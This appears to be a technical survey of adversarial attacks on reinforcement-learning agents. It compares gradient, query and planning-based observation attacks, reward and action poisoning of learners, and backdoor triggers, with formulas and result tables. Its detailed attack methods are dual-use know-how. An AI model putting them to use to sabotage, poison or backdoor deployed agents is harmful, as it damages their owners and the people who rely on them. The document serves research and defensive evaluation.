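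$$\tilde{s}=s+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

Tiny changes to the input can be enough for an attack because they all push an action's score in the same direction. An Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.001 shifts an action's score by 0.00001. With the right signs, the shifts add up to 0.28, but with random signs most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.0017, 168 times smaller.

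A gradient is accurate only near the current input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$s_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(s_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J(s_k))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each input within ε of its original value. Andam and colleagues, for example, take ten steps of size ε/10.

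### Four kinds of access

An attacker needs the victim's weights to calculate exact gradients. Without them, it can calculate gradients on a surrogate and hope that the resulting disturbance also fools the victim. It can train the surrogate in the victim's environment, or train it to imitate recorded pairs of observations and actions.

An attacker who can query the victim can estimate gradients instead. It raises one input by a small amount η, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

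$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{J(s+\eta e_i)-J(s-\eta e_i)}{2\eta}$$

where eᵢ stands for a change to input i alone. For the Atari agent, one gradient would take 56,448 queries, and the attacker would need a new gradient at the next step. Many query attacks therefore don't estimate gradients at all. SimBA and Square Attack, both designed for image classifiers, try random changes and keep those that help.

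An attacker without gradients can still add random noise or a fixed pattern. Some black-box attackers do use gradients, which they take from a network they train themselves on rewards or observations.

### Why changing the next action may not hurt the victim

FGSM and PGD usually treat each step separately. In their 2021 paper introducing PA-AD, Sun and colleagues prove that several common attacks of this kind can miss the most damaging disturbance, even if they solve each step perfectly.

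An example with the same structure as one of their proofs shows why. A robot can cross a bridge or take a detour. The detour earns 5, crossing safely earns 10, and falling off earns nothing. Without an attack, the robot chooses the bridge 80% of the time and crosses safely in 90% of those cases, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. Suppose the attacker can shift the probability of choosing the bridge by up to 20 percentage points and the probability of crossing safely by up to 60.

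An attacker who always makes the robot's preferred action less likely reduces the probabilities to 60% and 30%. The robot's expected reward is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. This attack partly protects the robot by steering it away from the bridge, whereas an attacker who steered it onto the bridge every time and disturbed it there would lower the expected reward to 3.

Following the gradient of the robot's own critic works no better. The critic was trained without an attack, so it assigns the bridge a value of 9 and the detour a value of 5, and an attacker who follows its gradient also pushes the robot towards the detour. A critic trained under attack would assign the bridge a value of 3.

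The proofs establish only that such environments exist. In many games, spoiling each action separately does a great deal of damage.

### SA-RL and PA-AD

SA-RL, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains a second agent to attack the first. At each step this agent sees the true state and outputs a disturbance, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. It can learn by trial and error that luring the robot onto the bridge brings it more reward later. It never uses the victim's weights, but in an Atari game it has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step.

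PA-AD divides the job in two. A "director", which also learns by RL, chooses the action â towards which to push the victim. An "actor", which does not learn, then uses the victim's gradients to find a suitable disturbance:

$$\tilde{s}=\arg\max_{\lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert\le\varepsilon}\Big[\pi(\hat{a}\mid\tilde{s})-\max_{a\ne\hat{a}}\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\Big]$$

In a game with 18 buttons, the director has only 18 options. If the victim picks actions at random from a distribution, the director instead chooses which direction to shift the probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that choosing only a direction doesn't weaken the best available attack, because at least one of the most damaging attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction.

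PA-AD's guarantee, like SA-RL's, requires a perfect solution, but in practice the actor only approximates one. It takes a single gradient step against ordinary Atari agents and solves a simplified version of the problem against random policies.

Sun and colleagues also tested random noise and attacks that use gradients without planning ahead, so we can separate the effects of gradients and planning. The table gives the victim's average score, and all attacks in a row have the same limit on disturbances. The gradient attack without planning is one step of FGSM in the Atari games. For the simulated robots it is MaxDiff, which changes the policy's output as much as possible at each step.

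| Environment | Inputs | No attack | Random noise | Gradients only | Planning only (SA-RL) | Both (PA-AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Images | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | Images | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | Images | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
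| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

In the three Atari games, SA-RL trained for five million frames, as did PA-AD, but did barely more damage than random noise. A gradient step that needed no training did far more. For the robots, planning mattered more than gradients. SA-RL beat MaxDiff on all three and also beat PA-AD on HalfCheetah. A stronger attack that trains its own critic but doesn't plan still left the robots with scores of 794, 489 and 268. PA-AD's robot scores come from the best of 50 trained attackers, so small differences between it and SA-RL mean little.

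With enough training on a small problem, the advantage of gradients can disappear. In CartPole, where the agent observes four numbers and has two actions, SA-RL and PA-AD ended up equally damaging, though PA-AD reached that level sooner. But on a two-legged robot that normally scored about 4,500, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each attack and found a large difference. About a tenth of the PA-AD attackers cut the score to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. Only one SA-RL attacker brought it below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. Someone who tried SA-RL with only a few settings would probably have judged the robot safe from attack.

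Even so, an owner shouldn't rely on PA-AD alone. Sun and colleagues trained one Hopper agent to withstand PA-AD, which then reduced its score from 3,449 to 2,521, but SA-RL reduced it to 1,529.

### A black-box attack that beat white-box ones

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a black-box attack that did more damage than every white-box attack they tested on five simulated control tasks. The victim agents saw only camera images and chose continuous actions.

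SEBA's attacker trains its own critic on disturbed images and the rewards that follow them. For each disturbed image s′, the critic's target is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_{t+1})}\big[Q(s'_{t+1},a)\big]$$

The next image is disturbed too, so the estimate includes the effects of later attacks. Another network, the generator, learns to produce disturbances that lower the estimate. Its gradients come from the attacker's critic, so they show only which disturbed images tend to come before low rewards, not how a pixel would change the victim's action.

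| Task | No attack | PGD (white-box) | MaxDiff (white-box) | PA-AD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) | SEBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 147 | 52 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 324 | 69 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 186 | 33 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 1 |

PGD and MaxDiff had exact gradients, but they aimed to disrupt each step separately, while SEBA aimed to minimise the victim's total reward. Switching SEBA's critic to clean training images weakened the attack, raising the victim's score on Walker Walk from 36 to 118. Like the robot's critic in the bridge example, a critic trained on clean images overrates states where the attacker could do damage later.

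Like PGD, SimBA didn't plan ahead. It had no gradients, but it beat PGD on four of the five tasks by making 400 queries at every step. An attacker with the victim's weights could also have used SimBA, by running those queries on its own copy of the network, so PGD's poor results reflect the method and not the value of having the weights.

PA-AD was the only white-box attack that also tried to minimise total reward. The SEBA paper tested it with the same image generator as SEBA, and attributes its weak results to the difficulty of searching over roughly 20,000 pixel values. The original PA-AD avoids this search. On Cheetah Run, its director would choose a target action of six numbers, and the attack would use gradients to compute the pixel changes. The version tested may therefore have lost PA-AD's main advantage.

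PA-AD was the strongest attack in each of three Atari games. It reduced scores to 6 in Freeway, −21 in Pong and 443 in Alien, while SEBA reduced them to 10, 3 and 982. Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD's full access to gradients, but MaxDiff had the same access and reduced scores only to 21, 15 and 3,364. PA-AD also trained on two million interactions with the environment, 25 times as many as SEBA. Its advantage seems to require both gradients and planning, and some of it may come from the extra training.

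### Exact gradients and a surrogate's gradients

A more direct test runs the same attack twice, once with the victim's gradients and once with a surrogate's. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, does this for nine attacks. Its own attack, AAT, trains a transformer on 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks disturbed an agent. The transformer takes earlier disturbances into account when producing the next, and favours disturbances that reduced later rewards. In the black-box version, both the recordings and the gradients come from surrogates whose algorithms and network architectures differ from the victim's.

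The table gives average scores for DQN victims, with the exact-gradient result first and the surrogate result second.

| Game | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 | 34 / 118 | 46 / 98 | 7 / 28 |
| Pong | 20 | −20 / 18 | −21 / −10 | −21 / −18 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 / 2,015 | 789 / 894 | 409 / 569 |

In Pong, FGSM produced nearly the worst possible score when it used the victim's exact gradients, but had almost no effect when it used a surrogate's. The AAT paper suggests that FGSM's disturbances exploit quirks of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Transfer from a surrogate worked much better in the experiment that Behzadan and Munir describe, where the attacker knew the victim's reward function.

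AAT lost much less effectiveness than FGSM when the gradients came from a surrogate. With exact gradients, it was no better than FGSM in Chopper Command and barely better in Pong, so its more elaborate method helped mainly when the gradients were unreliable. Planning may explain this, but unlike FGSM, AAT also had 40,000 recordings to learn from.

In some results, attacks were stronger without the victim's exact gradients. Against victims trained with TRPO and PPO in Pong, PA-AD reduced the score to about −10 with exact gradients, but to −14 and −16 with a surrogate. An attacker with the victim's weights could have trained the same surrogate, so the exact-gradient attackers were probably poorly trained.

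The results for three other games, Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, cannot be used to measure the gap because they appear to contain a copying error. Most of the black-box averages match the white-box averages to the last digit, even though the reported spread differs.

### Attacking agents that have to cooperate

Andam and colleagues ask whether an attacker needs a surrogate of the victim's policy. They test their attacks in 22 environments on teams of agents that must coordinate, for example by attacking the same enemy in the combat game StarCraft.

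Their Misalign attack needs only the agents' observations. It trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its n − 1 teammates, which works when the agents have a consistent picture of the situation. The attacker then uses PGD to find disturbances that make the predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert^2$$

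where oᵢ is agent i's observation, o₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and δ is the disturbance. One agent might now see the weakest enemy on the left while another sees it on the right. Misalign relies on gradients as heavily as a white-box attack does, but they come from a network that contains nothing about the victims' policies.

Their other attack, Hadamard, uses no gradients and cannot read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's inputs, chosen so that the patterns are perpendicular to one another. With four inputs, one agent might receive (+, +, +, +) and another (+, −, +, −). Andam and colleagues include a baseline with random signs, which helps to show whether the pattern matters or only the size of the changes.

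In several tasks, Misalign matched or beat an imitation-based attack, although that attack also needed the agents' actions. Observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough to train Misalign's network.

The white-box and imitation baselines both minimise the probability of each agent's best action:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\pi(a_i^*\mid o_i+\delta_i)$$

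The imitation attack simply replaces π with its surrogate. Neither baseline considers later rewards or tries to break up the team's coordination. An attacker with the weights might therefore do better than the white-box baseline, and Misalign's objective, rather than any weakness of surrogates, may explain why it beats the imitation attack.

### When resistance to gradients is misleading

An agent can withstand simple gradient attacks and still be easy to defeat with other attacks. The AAT paper also tested a DQN agent that had been trained against attacks and scored 17.9 in Pong. FGSM reduced its score only to 16.1, even with exact gradients, but PA-AD reduced it to −4.7 and AAT to −10.2.

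Training can also make gradients less useful to an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by RL, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Under a PGD attack, one network classified 5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after supervised training and 56% after RL training. Its accuracy on clean images was only two or three percentage points lower with RL.

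They found that RL training made the gradients smaller and their directions unstable. The unstable directions probably matter more, at least if their PGD keeps only the signs of the gradients, as the formula above does, because shrinking a gradient doesn't change its signs.

Harmful disturbances still existed, however, and attackers could find them using a supervised network with the same architecture. These disturbances greatly reduced the RL-trained classifier's accuracy, so the surrogate's gradients were more useful to attackers than the victim's own. Zou and colleagues built a stronger defence by combining RL with adversarial training. Under a stronger version of PGD, this combination kept 36% accuracy, compared with 25% for supervised learning with adversarial training.

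These classifiers make a single decision about each image, so the result may not carry over to agents that act over many steps. Sun and colleagues found that a DQN agent was much easier to attack with gradients than an image classifier with a similar network. With changes of at most 0.005 per pixel, PGD made the agent choose a randomly selected action in every case, but made the classifier output a randomly selected label only 15% of the time. They point out that DQN is trained to predict rewards accurately, and nothing in that training keeps the scores of different actions far apart. Zou and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the DQN result shows that RL training doesn't always protect agents from gradient attacks.

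### Separating gradients from planning, training and queries

Most of these comparisons change several things at once.

| Comparison | Do both minimise long-run reward? | Same amount of training? | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD and SA-RL, Atari | Yes | Yes | PA-AD, by a wide margin |
| SEBA and PGD, camera-based control | No, only SEBA | No, PGD needs none | SEBA |
| SEBA and PA-AD, camera-based control | Yes | No, PA-AD had 25 times as many interactions | SEBA, against an altered PA-AD |
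| SEBA and PA-AD, Atari | Yes | No, PA-AD had 25 times as many interactions | PA-AD |
| AAT with exact and surrogate gradients, three Atari games | Yes | Yes, 40,000 recordings each | Exact gradients, by a smaller margin |

Only the first and last rows keep both the objective and the amount of training the same. Gradients helped in both, but how much depended on what the attacker used instead. SA-RL had to search through thousands of pixel values with no gradient from the victim and achieved almost nothing. AAT used gradients from a surrogate, and against DQN it still did most of the damage it could do with exact gradients. For agents that see images, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some usable gradient, and a smaller part from having the victim's own. This holds only for attacks that transfer well, and FGSM did not.

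Queries can replace gradients if the attacker has enough time. SimBA uses 400 queries per step, so it would need 4,000 queries a second against a robot that makes ten decisions a second. SEBA makes all its queries before the attack, 800,000 for the control tasks.

For agents that observe only a few numbers, planning contributes more to an attack's damage than gradients do. An owner who tests such an agent only with PGD, because they believe white-box attacks are the strongest, could miss failures that an outsider without access to the weights would find.

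## The attacker's goal and continuous actions

PA-AD and SEBA are designed to lower an agent's reward, while LCB-H and U2 are designed to teach it a particular policy. These goals require different information, and an attack that achieves one may fail at the other. Continuous actions mainly complicate teaching a policy, because the agent cannot match an exact action, such as a steering angle, every time.

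### What counts as success

In their paper on VA2C-P, Sun and colleagues express both goals as a loss that the attacker tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\check\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\check\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big],\qquad L_{\text{target}}(\check\pi)=\operatorname{distance}(\check\pi,\pi^\dagger)$$

Here π̌ is the policy the agent ends up with after poisoning. The first loss is the agent's expected reward, and the second is any measure of how far π̌ is from the target policy π†.

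When an attacker aims to lower the learner's reward, no particular score defines success. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit both the number of steps on which the attacker changes the reward and the size of each change. They judge the attack by the best policy the learner finds at any point in training. This test is demanding because an attack fails if the learner finds a good policy early and only later gets worse.

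For target policies, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do set a threshold. The learner must follow the target in all but a shrinking share of episodes, and the attacker's cost must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The learner has to match the target only in states that the target policy visits, so an agent taught to take a certain road could behave in any way on other roads. One measure in their experiments is the distance between the weights of the victim's network and those of the target network. A large distance doesn't prove that an attack failed, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

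In the query-based attack by Lee and colleagues, which steers the victim to a target state, the attacking agent receives this reward at each step until the victim arrives:

$$\hat R_t=\lVert d_{t-1}\rVert-\lVert d_t\rVert-I_t$$

Here d is the victim's distance from the attacker's target, and I is 1 if the victim has reached its own goal and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues measure success by how often the victim reaches the attacker's target in an episode of 1,000 steps.

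A backdoor attack succeeds if the trigger causes the behavior the attacker wants and the agent still performs normally without it. During training, the attack in *TooBadRL* (2025) periodically overrides the learner and executes the attacker's chosen action while the trigger is present, to strengthen the link between trigger and action.

### Is lowering reward harder than teaching a policy?

Sun and colleagues argue that lowering reward is usually harder than teaching the learner a given policy when the attacker doesn't know the environment. An attacker with a target policy can directly calculate how far the learner is from it. An attacker who wants low reward must first find the worst behaviour, which is as hard as an ordinary RL problem, and then lead the learner to it. This second step is as hard as a target-policy attack if all policies are about equally difficult to teach.

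They illustrate the first difficulty with an action that earns little at once but eventually leads to a state with a very high reward. An attacker who judged actions only by their immediate reward would mistake this action for a bad one and help the learner by pushing it towards that action.

The assumption that all policies are equally hard to teach is doubtful. An attacker who replaces actions, as in LCB-H, cannot teach the worst policy, because the minimum gap is zero for that policy. Luo and colleagues also note that their attack needs more manipulation when the target policy has a low value. For attackers of this kind, Sun and colleagues may therefore understate how hard it is to drive reward to its minimum.

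However, an attacker can do a lot of harm without finding the worst policy. Xu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the algorithm can't find the most damaging attack, so they look for one that is merely effective. Their attacks change rewards on a small fraction of steps and don't learn from past observations. In most tests, the attacks greatly lowered the scores of learners such as DQN, PPO and SAC. They work because a learner may explore too little and settle on a poor policy. In a task such as making a simulated robot walk, most policies are poor, so the attacker hardly needs to choose which one the learner settles on.

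Lowering a trained agent's reward may be easier than steering it to some other state if the attacker can read the agent's network. Lee and colleagues point out that the network contains information about which actions serve the agent's own goal. An attacker can lower the reward by pushing the agent away from those actions. The network contains no information about how to reach some other state, so Lee and colleagues train a separate agent to steer it there.

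This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because their attacker starts with a target policy, while Lee and colleagues' attacker starts with only a target state. In both cases, much of the work is finding a policy that does what the attacker wants, and teaching a target policy looks easier largely because someone has already found one.

### Where the target policy comes from

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Sun and colleagues for testing only naive target policies. Sun and colleagues ran targeted tests in CartPole and a simulated moon lander, and in both the target policy was always to go right. Anyone can write down that policy without knowing the environment. In CartPole, always going right also makes the pole fall, so this test hardly separates teaching the agent a policy from lowering its reward.

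More complicated targets usually require training in a copy of the environment, as with the robot that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues taught to run backwards. They used the same method to make a car in a valley climb the hill opposite the intended one, which it can do only by swinging back and forth to gain speed. They also used it to make a pendulum stay at a right angle instead of upright.

Luo and colleagues did something similar for LCBT, training each target policy in the test environment with an added restriction on where the agent could go. An attacker who could do this would have a working copy of the environment and could use it to estimate the worst action in every state before the attack began. LCBT gathers that information at a cost during the attack. The experiments therefore test whether LCBT can teach a given target policy without using knowledge of the MDP. They don't show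 how an attacker without that knowledge would obtain a useful target.

### Accepting a range of actions

Many algorithms for continuous control draw each action at random from a bell curve, so the probability of choosing any exact value, such as 0.3, is zero. If only exact matches counted, the learner would miss the target on practically every step, and an attacker who replaced every non-target action could never stop.

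Luo and colleagues therefore accept any action within a radius r of the target action:

$$\mathcal{A}_h^\dagger(s)=\{a:\ l(a,\pi_h^\dagger(s))\le r\}$$

where l is a measure of distance, such as ordinary Euclidean distance. A learned policy is acceptable if all its actions fall within this range. Among the acceptable policies, the attacker tries to make the one with the highest value, π°, look like the best policy overall.

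A wider radius makes the attack easier, because the learner more often finds an acceptable action by chance. It may also raise the value of π°, which makes the minimum gap larger.

Chance matters because the attack isolates the acceptable actions. Normally an action just outside the radius is worth almost as much as one just inside, so a learner can improve gradually. Under attack, every action outside the radius leads to a bad outcome, and the learner gets no signal that it is close. Luo and colleagues suggest delaying the attack for some episodes so that the learner can find the acceptable range first.

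The accepted radius also affects the behaviour the attacker gets. In one of their tasks, a vehicle receives more reward the closer it is to a central point, and the target policy keeps it outside a circle of radius 1 around that point. The accepted radius is 0.31, so a single accepted action can bring the vehicle to within 0.69 of the centre. Entering the circle increases the reward, and π° is the acceptable policy with the highest reward. The agent can therefore match the target perfectly by this measure while entering the circle that the target policy was defined to avoid.

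Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also allow a set of acceptable actions in each state, for cases where the attacker can't force the exact target. They require all the acceptable policies to visit the same states. Otherwise, the learner might choose the most rewarding acceptable action and end up in a state where the attacker can't control what it learns.

Xu and Singh use the average distance from the target action, divided by the largest possible distance between two actions. This can give very different results from counting the actions that fall within a radius of the target. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the target is always 1. An agent that always chooses 0.9 scores 0.05 on Xu and Singh's measure, and so does an agent that chooses 1 on 95% of steps and −1 on the rest. With a radius of 0.0625, the first agent never matches the target, while the second matches it 95% of the time.

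Their attack lowers each reward by Δ times this distance, so near misses change the reward only slightly. If a learner's average distance from the target is at most 0.05 over a million steps, and Δ is 1, the total change in reward is at most 50,000. The attacker must choose a Δ large enough to make the target policy the best one, but it can't calculate how large that is because it doesn't know the true rewards or the transitions.

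Backdoor attacks also need a tolerance when actions are continuous. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the trigger is a series of actions, and the attacker wants the victim to respond with another series. With continuous actions, a response counts as a success if it is close enough to the intended one. The paper reports that the attack worked as well in a two-player game with five-dimensional actions as it did with discrete actions.

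### How LCBT looks for the worst action

LCBT does nothing when the learner picks an action inside the radius. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one it currently estimates to be worst, using a lower confidence bound as LCB-H does.

To make this work for continuous states and actions, Luo and colleagues group them. The attacker divides the state space into M fixed regions and treats all states in a region alike. It groups actions using a binary tree for each step of the episode. If actions range from −1 to 1, the root covers the whole range, its two children cover −1 to 0 and 0 to 1, and their children each cover a quarter of the range. Every node has one representative action, which the attacker executes when it selects that node.

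After each episode, the attacker updates its value estimates for the nodes it used. It adds the immediate reward to the rewards from the rest of the episode, but counts those later rewards only if the learner stayed inside the radius on every later step. For a node at depth D, the lower confidence bound is

$$L=\hat Q-\frac{H-h+1}{\sqrt{2N}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{2Mk\sum_{h}|\mathcal T_k^h|}{\delta_1}}-L_sd_s-\nu_1\rho^{D}$$

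Here Q̂ is the estimate, N is the number of times the attacker has used the node in this region of states, and k is the current episode. The sum is the number of nodes in all the trees, and δ₁ is an accepted probability of error. The first subtracted term allows for chance, and the second allows for differences between states in the same region. The third allows for differences between the actions that the node covers, and it shrinks by a factor ρ at each level of the tree.

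A node's children often give a tighter bound than the node itself, so the attacker combines them in a second value, B. For a leaf, B equals L. For any other node,

$$B=\max\big\{L,\ \min(B_{\text{left}},B_{\text{right}})\big\}$$

The attacker starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the lower B until it reaches a leaf. It then executes that leaf's representative action.

A leaf splits in two once the deduction for chance is no larger than the deduction for the node's width. By then, most of the uncertainty comes from grouping different actions together, and more samples of the same action would not help much. The new leaves start with a bound of minus infinity, so the attacker tries them. If ρ is one half, each level needs roughly four times as many samples as the one above before a leaf can split. The tree therefore grows deep only around actions that look bad.

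LCBT's estimates count later rewards either in full or not at all. LCB-H avoids this weakness by giving extra weight to the episodes it keeps, to make up for those it discards. Suppose the learner has an independent 90% chance of staying inside the radius at each step. In a ten-step episode, it stays inside for all nine steps after the first only 39% of the time, and LCBT records the later rewards as zero in the other 61% of episodes.

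The proof treats the average of these samples as an unbiased estimate of the action's value under π°. This seems true only if the learner no longer deviates from π°. Earlier in training, LCBT probably favours actions with a low immediate reward, which may not be the worst in the long run.

### What the theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the number of actions LCBT replaces satisfies

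$$\text{Cost}\le\frac{2\big(R+2H^2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_2)\,R}\big)}{\Delta_{\min}-2L_sd_s}+\frac{18MH^2\ln(2MHK^2/\delta_1)\sum_h|\mathcal T_K^h|}{(\Delta_{\min}-2L_sd_s)^2}$$

where R is the learner's dynamic regret and Δmin is the minimum gap, here measured for π°. An oracle attack that always substitutes the true worst action has a bound like the first term, but with ordinary regret, without the factor of 2, and with only Δmin in the denominator. The second term is the price of searching for the worst action.

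The search cost grows with the number of nodes, which is at most proportional to K^E for K episodes. The exponent E depends on ρ, and with the values Luo and colleagues chose for their experiments, it is 1/3 for one-dimensional actions, 1/2 for two dimensions and 5/7 for five. The bound on the search cost therefore gets closer to linear in K as the number of dimensions increases.

The theorem requires that π° be better than the worst action in every state, and that values change smoothly with both states and actions. The attacker must also divide the states finely enough that values within a region differ by less than half the minimum gap. If the regions are too large, the denominators can reach zero, which would make the bound meaningless.

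Luo and colleagues point out that a fine enough partition always exists when the gap is positive. However, the attacker can't calculate the gap without knowing the MDP, so it can't check whether its partition is fine enough. It could choose a very fine one to be safe, but the second term of the bound grows with the number of regions. Making the regions ten times narrower multiplies their number by 100 in two dimensions and by 100,000 in five.

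### Tests on three small tasks

Luo and colleagues tested LCBT on three tasks with ten steps per episode. In the first, a slider moves along a rod that runs from −1 to 1, and longer moves bring higher rewards. If the slider falls off, the episode ends with a reward of −1. The target policy keeps the slider between −0.7 and 0.7. The second is the vehicle task, and the third is a five-dimensional version of it. The learners were PPO, TD3 and DDPG, the algorithm TD3 is based on.

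After training, they took states that the target policy visits and measured how often the attacked agent's action fell within the radius. The table gives this agreement at two points in training, 100,000 steps apart. The share of all actions that the radius covers is calculated from the published settings. It is smaller if the target action lies near the edge of the range.

| Task | Radius | Share of actions covered | Learner | Oracle attack | LCBT |
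|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, one dimension | 0.0625 | 6% | DDPG | 99.8%, 99.9% | 99.1%, 99.1% |
| Slider, one dimension | 0.0625 | 6% | PPO | 98.6%, 98.6% | 98.6%, 99.5% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | 0.31 | 8% | DDPG | 83.6%, 77.5% | 72.7%, 70.7% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | 0.31 | 8% | TD3 | 99.6%, 99.9% | 99.1%, 98.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | 0.497 | 0.5% | DDPG | 82.5%, 88.1% | 52.8%, 64.6% |
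| Vehicle, five dimensions | 0.497 | 0.5% | TD3 | 95.9%, 98.3% | 97.0%, 97.4% |

LCBT nearly matched the oracle attack except against DDPG in the vehicle tasks. In those tasks, the choice of learner mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. At the first measurement in two dimensions, full knowledge raised agreement from 73% to 84% against DDPG, while replacing DDPG with TD3 raised it to 99% without that knowledge. This fits the theorem, in which the attack cost depends on how well the learner copes with a changing environment. The attack also needed fewer interventions against TD3 than against DDPG in the two-dimensional task.

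If misses were independent, an agent with 73% agreement would stay within the radius for all ten steps in only about 4% of episodes, compared with 90% for an agent with 99% agreement.

The paper's tables don't include agreement for unattacked agents. In the vehicle tasks, such an agent would also start by driving towards the centre, so it would probably match the target for the first few steps. The reward curves are somewhat reassuring, because the attacked agents' rewards in the one- and two-dimensional tasks approach those of the target policy.

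The slider task also breaks the theorem's smoothness condition. A move that barely keeps the slider on the rod earns a reward, but a slightly longer one ends the episode with a penalty. LCBT worked anyway, so the condition may be stricter than the attack needs in practice.

### Disturbing the actions of a trained agent

LAS and the query-based attack also handle continuous actions, but they act only at test time, so they leave the agent's policy unchanged. Both add a disturbance to the agent's action, which makes sense only for continuous actions, because a number can't be added to a choice such as "left". Luo and colleagues' comparison table lists LCBT and these two attacks as handling continuous actions. This is an advance for LCBT over LCB-H, whereas the other two were designed only for continuous actions.

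In the LAS paper, Lee and colleagues describe a simpler attack, MAS, that treats each step separately and has the same budget b for each. LAS can divide a total budget B unevenly over a window of steps. It calculates a disturbance for each step in a simulated run, then scales these disturbances to fit the budget, applies the first one, and plans again with the remaining budget.

The attacker doesn't have the true reward function, so for a PPO agent LAS assumes that actions the agent is likely to choose are good ones. LAS looks ahead to decide when to use its budget, but according to the published pseudocode, the simulated agent takes its normal actions, so LAS doesn't simulate the effects of its own disturbances.

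This was still enough to beat MAS. Lee and colleagues attacked a PPO agent that uses two controls to land a simulated spacecraft. With a budget of 3 over five steps, or 0.6 per step for MAS, only LAS was effective. With a budget of 5, MAS had a visible effect and LAS reduced the reward severely. LAS's advantage shrank at larger budgets, when both attacks did about as much damage as they could. In one episode, the spacecraft had already landed when LAS made it rise and hover, wasting fuel until time ran out.

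Lee and colleagues tested the query-based attack on two simulated robots that drive to randomly placed goals. The attacker's goal was at least a set distance from the robot's. When that distance was 1.0, the simpler robot reached the attacker's goal an average of 11.3 times per episode and its own goal 0.5 times. The second robot, which steers with two separate wheels, reached the attacker's goal 5.2 times and its own 4.5 times.

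These attackers saw only the robot's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal. Attackers that also saw the robot's observations did worse, reaching their goal 5.9 times with the first robot and 1.5 times with the second. Training seems to explain the difference. On the simpler robot, only two of the five attackers that saw the observations learned to earn high rewards, compared with four of the five that did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the robot's actions already contained enough information and that the observations acted as noise.

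They expect steering through actions to be harder than steering through false observations, because the robot still sees where it really is and corrects for each push with its next move. Robots that often used their controls at full strength were also harder to steer.

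## Whether attack costs can be put on one scale

The attacks on continuous actions measure effort in different units. LCBT counts replaced actions, LAS limits the total size of its disturbances, and the query-based attack trained for five million steps before it disturbed anything. Converting between these units takes assumptions that papers rarely state, and the choice of unit can change which attack seems to need the least effort. The effort needed to teach a policy also depends on the environment and the target policy, and in some environments no low-effort attack exists.

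### What researchers count

At least nine units are in use. In the formulas below, a tilde or a hat marks whatever the attacker has altered, and D is the batch of experience from one round of training.

| Unit | Formula | Example of use | Does the attacker set it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed | $\sum_t \mathbb{1}[\tilde a_t\ne a_t]$ | Liu and Lai | No |
| Total change in reward | $\sum_t \lvert r_t-\hat r_t\rvert$ | Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | No |
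| Largest change in reward per step | $\max_t \lvert r_t-\hat r_t\rvert$ | Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| Steps off the target policy | $\sum_t \mathbb{1}[a_t\ne\pi^\dagger(s_t)]$ | Liu and Lai | No |
| Training rounds poisoned | $\sum_k \mathbb{1}[\tilde D_k\ne D_k]$ | VA2C-P | Yes |
| Share of data poisoned | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}[\text{step } t \text{ altered}]$ | SleeperNets | Yes |
| Size of observation change | $\max_t \lVert\tilde s_t-s_t\rVert_\infty$ | PA-AD | Yes |
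| Queries to the victim | queries per step × steps | SimBA | Yes |
| Attacker's training | steps of practice before the attack | SA-RL | Yes |

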